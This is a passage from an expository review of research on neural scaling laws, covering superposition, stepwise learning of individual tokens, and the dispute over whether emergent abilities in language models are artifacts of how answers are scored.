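Other mathematical models also show a power law in the data producing a power law in the loss. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved one such model exactly in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* and found that loss stops improving when the power law in the data ends.

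### Storing more features than dimensions

The second explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. The network represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width, and a feature of the text corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. A network can store more than m features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition, but activating one feature then also slightly activates others.

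*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a toy model with up to 10,240 features. Feature i appears in an input with probability p_i and a random strength. The model compresses the input x to m numbers, h = Wᵀx, and tries to recover it as y = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and y. Adjusting weight decay controls how many features the model stores, however often each one appears.

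With weak superposition, the model stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do, as in the quantization model.

With strong superposition, the model stores all the features and the loss comes from their overlaps. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

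√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which is close to √(1/m) when ν is much larger than m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m. With 50,000 directions, the squared overlap is about 0.0010 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0005 in 2,000. Liu and colleagues tried feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and in a straight line, and the loss fell with width to the power 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The frequencies mattered only when they were very uneven. If p_i is proportional to i^−α, the exponent stays near 1 until α reaches about 1.5, and then rises as 2(α − 1).

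Liu and colleagues examined real models from four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps in the matrix that turns the network's final numbers into token probabilities. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After allowing for a separate floor for each family and test text, they found that the loss fell as m^−α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's parameter count grows as about m^2.52, and its loss falls with parameter count to the power 0.35, which implies a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

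These exponents are hard to explain with weak superposition. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so weak superposition would give a width exponent of α − 1, close to 0. This argument depends on tokens being the right features to count. The overlap measurement is weaker evidence, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. It fits the geometry but does not show that overlaps cause the loss. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They assume that loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, and expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

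### Following the loss on each token

Both explanations make claims about what happens beneath the average loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked there directly, in more than 110 training runs on Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They varied one quantity at a time:

- For training steps, they followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens.
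- For data, they ran 50 experiments with a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens.
- For size, they trained 60 models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

At many points they recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text. A token here means one occurrence in its context, so the same word in two sentences counts twice. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped within a fairly short interval and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues described each curve with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped step:

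ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here t is the training step, the amount of data, or the model size. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ, the learning time, is its midpoint. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time, so the timing does not depend mainly on the seed.

The slope of a sigmoid is a pulse that peaks at τ and is near zero elsewhere. When the researchers aligned the pulses, the average for tokens learned early looked much like the average for tokens learned late. Averages for web text, mathematics, code and other kinds of text also had nearly the same shape. The tokens differed mainly in when the drop came. Many had early learning times, and progressively fewer had later ones. Wang and colleagues call this distribution the learning-time spectrum, p(τ), and it approximately follows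 a power law.

The total loss falls fastest when many tokens are dropping at once. If g is the average pulse, the rate at which the loss falls is

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

which adds up copies of one pulse, each shifted to a learning time and weighted by how many tokens have that learning time. If p(τ) is proportional to τ^−1.5 and the pulses are narrow, the loss above the floor falls as t^−0.5. By the time training has lasted four times as long, the loss is falling at one-eighth of the rate, and half of the avoidable loss remains. No single token follows this curve.

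The reconstruction closely matched the measured rate for training steps, data and size. Some of this agreement is expected, because curves that fit every token well must add up to roughly the right total. Replacing each token's pulse with the average one made little difference, which is more informative. A single sigmoid can capture only one drop per token, so the method would miss the repeated improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw.

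This leaves the question of why the learning times follow a power law. Wang and colleagues found that models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context earlier than those that need a long one. They argue that language is hierarchical, with many more possible patterns at each higher level and each pattern occurring much less often, and that these two trends together produce a power law. Hierarchy alone does not guarantee a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) reports an S-shaped learning curve for an artificial hierarchical language. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. It learned short expressions before long ones, but its loss fell in nearly a straight line, with no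 clear power law.

Finally, they used learning times to change the training text. They estimated learning times for a billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then ranked passages by how many of their tokens the model would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they restarted training from step 2,000 with more high-ranked passages and fewer low-ranked ones, validation loss fell 11% faster. A second method, which kept adjusting the mixture during training, gave a speedup of about 12%. In the arithmetic task, where they could compare learning times before and after such a change, the model learned examples earlier, but the individual drops did not become stronger. Learning times are therefore useful for choosing text, but this test does not show whether pattern frequency or something else determines them.

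### Predicting exponents from the statistics of text

If the text determines the exponent, researchers should be able to calculate it without fitting a scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues did this for models limited by data rather than size in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Their theory uses two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its lower limit as n^−γ.

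A correlation estimated from P tokens has random error of about P^−0.5. A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than this error, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). More text lets the model use longer contexts, and longer contexts reduce its uncertainty. Combining the two gives a loss above the floor that falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

provided that the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach.

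| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the useful context should take about 3.4 times as much text. Over most of the range tested, the predictions agreed with the measured exponents of small GPT-2-style models within the uncertainty. The estimate of γ is somewhat circular, because Cagnetta and colleagues derived it from the losses of trained models, as direct counting is infeasible. However, several architectures gave consistent values. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. These exponents are not directly comparable with those of the Chinchilla formula, because the rescaling used to compare the curves leaves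 out the floor.

### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in random walks on a network of 8,192 points with about 50,000 links. At each step, the walk moved to a random neighbour. The points had similar numbers of links, so neither the points nor the transitions had power-law frequencies. The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, and exponential curves fitted much worse.

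This seems to contradict Hutter's result that equally common features give an exponential curve, but in Hutter's model there is one right answer, and a single example is enough to learn it. In a random walk the next point is uncertain, so the model has to estimate probabilities, and the error in those estimates shrinks only gradually as examples accumulate. Even a program that just counts transitions has an avoidable loss that falls as 1/D. Like Hutter's model, the arithmetic task of Wang and colleagues had one right answer per expression and lacked a clear power law.

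A power law in the loss is therefore not by itself evidence of a power law in the data, though the data can still affect the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic language, starting with bigrams, where each token depends only on the one before it. The size exponent was 0.98 for bigrams, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real web text. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout.

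### Why larger models retain rare tasks

Both the quantization model and the superposition account treat a larger network mainly as one with more room. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) adds an effect of training. In a toy model with 32 tasks, a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A small network can start to learn a rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrite the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks well, so their updates become weak and what it learned from the rare example survives.

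To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted invented tasks into the training text. The tasks included comparing two tokens according to a hidden order and doing modular addition. Their frequency ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also solved examples they had not seen in training.

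Another test changed the spacing of the examples but not their total number. Models did worse when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when they arrived at short intervals. Forgetting between examples can explain this difference, which total exposure cannot. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost at right angles to the direction that improved the comparison task, while in the 20-million-parameter model they often aligned with it by chance. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or ones trained far beyond the usual amount of text, and they present their explanation as a complement to others. Their explanation suggests that developers who want a model to learn a rare task may find it cheaper to include more examples than to train a larger model.

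### Where the explanations conflict

The main disagreement is over whether the frequencies of patterns in the text determine how loss falls with model size. In the quantization model, these frequencies fully determine the exponent, while under strong superposition they hardly matter unless they are very uneven. Liu and colleagues' toy model produces both results, so the open question is which regime real language models are in. The width exponents they measured support strong superposition.

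Each explanation could hold for a different kind of scaling. Overlapping features might limit what a model gains from greater width, while the frequencies of patterns might limit what it gains from more text. Liu and colleagues studied only size, and Cagnetta and colleagues only data, so their results are compatible. But the experiments on simplified language do not fit this division well, because the size exponent changed by a factor of two with the type of text while the data exponent hardly changed. These experiments are not decisive, because two-layer models may be too shallow to process real text, in which case the loss would reflect limited depth as well as limited storage.

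The explanations also make different predictions about individual tokens. Widening a network reduces all the overlaps together, so superposition implies that the loss on a typical token should fall gradually, while the quantization model implies that it should drop at particular sizes. Wang and colleagues fit sigmoids across model sizes, but their models covered only a twelvefold range of compute per token, and a broad sigmoid can also fit a gradual decline over such a range.

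A cleaner test would be to train language models of several widths, with depth fixed and plenty of text, on corpora that differ only in how uneven their pattern frequencies are. If frequencies set the size exponent, it should change from one corpus to the next. If superposition sets it, the loss above the floor should fall roughly as 1/m on every corpus. Researchers could then keep the corpus fixed and vary the amount of superposition through weight decay, as Liu and colleagues did in their toy model. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help distinguish real drops in loss on individual tokens from noise.

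## The claim that abilities appear abruptly, and the dispute over metrics

A model's average loss falls smoothly as scale grows, but its score on a particular task can stay at the level of guessing over many model sizes and then rise steeply. In 2022 researchers began to call such abilities emergent. A year later, critics replied that much of the steepness comes from the way researchers score the answers. Both sides agree that large models can do things small ones can't. They disagree about whether the change is sudden, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether anything new happens inside the network.

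### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay near random guessing until models reach a threshold scale, then rise well above chance. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

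"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected published results for five families of models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) and plotted each model's score against its training compute. Graphs against parameter count looked much the same, because developers had usually increased size and compute together. In these tests, the prompt contained one or more solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting.

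- On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models did so until 68 billion.
- In word unscrambling, a model has to recover a word from its shuffled letters. LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters got nearly every answer wrong, and only larger ones began to succeed.
- On MMLU, the exam questions with four options, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. Models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.
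- Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models were still at chance, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was above it.

Methods can be emergent in the same sense. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. In one study, training on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

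The threshold for a given task varies between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody has tested these separately.

Two of the researchers also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by looking at the performance curves. They judged that 58 improved smoothly and 67 were emergent, including 42 that emerged only with PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and a fairly low share of the mathematics tasks were. The sorting required judgement. They classed a task about the periodic table as smooth, although the BIG-bench researchers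 had presented it as an example of a jump.

### Smooth loss and uneven tasks

A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, had described the same contrast as a problem for developers, who can predict a larger model's loss but not what it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which varies more than the seasonal average. One task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so the score on that task can change quickly while the average loss hardly changes. Wang and colleagues later found stepwise drops in the loss on individual tokens, which is consistent with this explanation.

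| Task | Model family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs | a Google model | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The first two rows look dramatic partly because these families contain so few large models. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher has none between 7 and 280 billion. The scores may have jumped somewhere in those gaps or climbed steadily across them, and we can't tell which from the data.

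BIG-bench was the first attempt to measure abruptness with a formula. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers contributed to the project, and most of its tasks improved smoothly with size. The BIG-bench researchers gave each task a score for "linearity", meaning how steadily performance rises, and one for "breakthroughness":

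(highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

Breakthroughness is negative if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The squared changes are 25, 100 and 4,900, with a median of 100. Dividing the range of 85 by the square root of that median gives a breakthroughness of 8.5. Four models whose scores rose in equal steps from 0% to 90% would get 3. Tasks with high values included detecting figures of speech and a modified form of arithmetic. But the BIG-bench researchers found that the leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

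### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general explanation. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. The probability that the model gets one token right is then p = e^(−ℓ), which also rises smoothly. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

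p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures behave very differently:

| Probability that each token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers grows about twelvefold, while the number of wrong tokens falls only from three to one. The same models therefore seem to gain an ability suddenly when researchers plot fully correct answers, but to improve steadily when they plot wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts.

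A small test makes the effect stronger. A model with p = 0.5 gets one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero and appear to lack the ability. The improvement also looks more abrupt when the family has few large models.

Multiple-choice scoring has a cut-off. A model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model of a given scale has a continuous score on each question, but the benchmark measures only the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. That probability can rise sharply even when the score changes slowly. For this to happen across a whole benchmark, many questions have to cross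 the threshold at about the same scale.

The formula makes the rise in GPT-3's addition scores look much less abrupt. If each answer had three digits with independent errors, then getting 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right would mean getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The score per digit still more than doubles between the last two models, but the larger one is over thirteen times the size of the other.

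### Tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model was right slightly more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

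Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. The objection is sound, but it matters less to the argument about scoring, which requires only a measure that tracks errors per token. Berti and colleagues also point out, correctly, that the graphs based on extra test questions use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The extra questions show that small models have some ability, but the rise in fully correct answers is as large as before.

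Schaeffer and colleagues could not run most other model families, so they examined the published BIG-bench results. They argue that if their explanation were wrong, a task that is emergent for some model family should be emergent under every reasonable metric. But of the 39 metrics that the tasks' designers preferred, at most 5 ever produced a high score on the breakthroughness formula. In the hand-sorted list of emergent tasks, two metrics, the multiple-choice grade and exact match with the target text, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

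This survey is weaker evidence than the arithmetic test. The 92% would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics. The cut-off for a high score was 100, but Berti and colleagues think values from 20 to 100 could also count. On the other hand, BIG-bench has over 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a few combinations would probably show a jump by chance.

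Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

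These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps under continuous metrics

If scoring rules cause all the jumps, none should remain under a continuous metric. Wei and colleagues had already checked this on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's score seemed to jump. On all six, the loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even while their scores were near chance, so the usual score didn't show this progress. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow", where it began to fall faster at about the size at which the score jumped. A cut-off in the scoring can't explain this change in the loss.

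They also found jumps on three tasks when they used metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. These jumps are weaker evidence than they seem, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that both metrics can rise steeply even when a model improves gradually. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run can score zero even if many of its single words are right.

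A continuous metric can also improve without any gain in ability. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts 0.7 on an option picked at random and 0.1 on each of the others scores 1.02 on average. If it instead gives each option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is still guessing. This weakens another of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when they switched to the Brier score. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on such tasks, so part of the smooth improvement may come from less confident guessing.

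In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The curves of the three models coincided, so a small model trained long enough to match a large model's loss also matched its scores. Results from another 28 models, trained separately on different amounts of text, mostly fell on the same curves.

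On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues suspect that these four are harder. For MMLU and C-Eval, they also measured the probability of the correct option, which varies continuously, and found the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability.

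They therefore propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A threshold in loss also implies one in size. If the amount of text is fixed and loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants, a model reaches the threshold loss η when

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Training on more text lowers the loss at every model size, so smaller models can reach this point. That helps explain why LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

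In Du and colleagues' graphs, the curve bends at the threshold, but scores then climb gradually as the loss falls. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and text, because losses on different text are not comparable. Equal loss also does not always mean equal ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

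Controlled training experiments have produced sharper transitions. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold for model size, and both thresholds were visible in the loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting point split into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even under a continuous metric.

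Sun and Wang (2025) looked for jumps in a much larger sample, using leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps in individual families. If each family has its own threshold, as the PaLM results suggest, the average across families will rise gradually.

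*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

### Which score matters

Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that their mathematics is correct but does not make the jumps unreal. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei has argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. A total with most of its digits correct is useless to someone adding up an invoice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about general abilities, and notes that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth metric. Users learn what a new model can do by trying to get work done with it, so they notice a skill when the all-or-nothing score rises.

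The computer scientist Boaz Barak explains this in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, with the example of an athlete training to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Barak points out that many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are like a long row of hurdles, because one mistake can ruin everything after it. In a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes correctly in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%.

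Researchers could still predict performance on such a task if they knew its steps in advance and could measure each one, but they often don't know how to break a task into parts before a person or model has solved it. Barak therefore doubts that an accurate forecast of a model's loss would reveal which tasks it could solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises the related worry that researchers may find a smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense because Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

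To show that an ability was predictable, researchers have to choose the metric and publish the predicted score before they train the larger model, rather than draw a smooth curve through existing results. Some have since tried to make such predictions in advance.

### What "emergent" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
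|---|---|---|
| Small models lack the ability and large ones have it | Du and colleagues found chance-level scores above a loss of 2.2, even with continuous metrics | With more test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found some arithmetic ability in small GPT-3 models |
| The change is sharp | Elbows in the loss on some BIG-bench tasks, and the thresholds for memorising biographies | The p^L calculation, and large gaps between the sizes tested |
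| Nobody could have predicted it | GPT-3's failure on Word in Context misled its developers | Smooth metrics exist for some tasks, if researchers choose them beforehand |
| The network has a new internal organisation | A few studies of small networks | Benchmark scores cannot settle it |

The four claims can be true or false separately. Du and colleagues' results support the first but not the second, because scores rise gradually after the threshold. A sharp jump can still be predictable if researchers know how p grows and how many tokens the answer has.

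Even the first claim is hard to establish, since a model may fail a test because of the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. A single general ability to learn from examples in the prompt may therefore appear with scale, rather than dozens of separate abilities. The models were older, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to more recent ones.

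Word in Context illustrates the third claim. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

The fourth claim is closest to what physicists and biologists mean by emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that it is the only one that deserves the name. In their account, a property is emergent when a simpler description, in terms of a few large-scale quantities, predicts how a system will behave without the details of its parts. Engineers can predict the flow of water from its mass and pressure, and need not follow each molecule. The change need not be sudden. They list five conditions and require at least some of them:

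- Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new state needs a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It develops a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
- Abilities that come from one task help with different ones.

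Krakauer and colleagues hold claims of emergence in language models to a higher standard than claims about fluids such as water. They use the term "knowledge-out" for emergence in which complex behaviour arises from simple parts, as a fluid's behaviour does from its molecules. A language model takes in an enormous amount of human knowledge during training ("knowledge-in"), and training adjusts every parameter individually, so training may simply have put an impressive ability there. They also give an example of a jump in performance without emergence. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last missing loop and then work perfectly, although nothing in it has reorganised itself.

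The dispute over metrics has little bearing on the fourth claim. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there is no evidence that a larger model is more than the sum of its parts, but the scoring experiments support a narrower conclusion. They measure only a model's outputs, and a network's internal organisation could change while every score rose smoothly.

Studies of small networks offer some direct evidence. One transformer, trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence, but note that another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures,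 including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training, and interprets this as a real reorganisation. Simultaneous changes are hard to attribute to a scoring rule, but by Krakauer and colleagues' standard, researchers would still have to identify what changed inside the network.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) agrees that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, but concludes that neural networks are already genuine cases of emergence. He uses the word much as Holtzman and colleagues do, for behaviour that nobody can derive from the parts. He also points out that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the outcome of training as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This shows that training is hard to predict in detail, but it does not supply the simpler description that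 Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter standard and apply it by asking three questions about any ability: whether a simple circuit in the network tracks it, whether altering that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities but have not yet asked them about most of the 137 on Wei and colleagues' list.

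## Repeated training runs and forecasts as tests of abruptness

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size, so they don't show whether a second run at the same size would have had a similar result. Researchers have since trained small models hundreds of times, tracked individual abilities during training, and tried to forecast abilities using models that lack them. The repeated runs suggest that some jumps are real, but that the model size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance. The best forecasts now extend to about a thousand times the compute of the models used to make them, though only on one mathematics benchmark.

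### Training the same model many times

A random seed is a number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers trained small transformers from 200 or 250 seeds at each size and kept everything else the same. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

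At the smallest size, every run failed the test. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one size. Someone who trains one model per size will probably get a result close to the most common score, and so see a jump.

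Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Single runs, laboratory A | Single runs, laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 45% | 43% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 | 70% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

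The average score across runs rises steadily with model size. But a laboratory that trains one model per size has a 68% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and two laboratories may see the jump at different model sizes. In most of the other cases, the scores zigzag. The real experiments varied in the same way. On a second task, counting from one number to another, seed 93 produced an abrupt curve and seed 205 produced a nearly straight one.

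Size still imposed a limit. On the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, and on the counting task, one-layer models of any width failed on longer sequences. The researchers regard this limit as the minimum capacity for the task. The minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size would usually overestimate it.

The researchers also checked whether their scoring rule had created the two groups. They replaced the share of fully correct answers with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the groups remained. This is good evidence that the scoring rule alone did not create them. But the choice of the worst token matters because, as the researchers point out, an average over all tokens would hide rare errors.

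Nobody can afford hundreds of pretraining runs of a large model, so researchers took the released half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They varied the proportion of MMLU questions and did 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or more, and above 20%, all scored around 25% or better. With the 10% mixture, a version with 1.5 billion parameters had no group near zero. The loss on MMLU answers also formed separate groups, but the ordinary training loss did not.

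Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the split mainly separates runs that learned to answer in the multiple-choice format from runs that didn't. The split is weaker evidence of differences in knowledge or reasoning. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, unlike separate pretraining runs.

Increasing a model's size does not always make the outcome of training more predictable. In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, but which rule they learned depended on the random seed.

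### Sudden changes within a run

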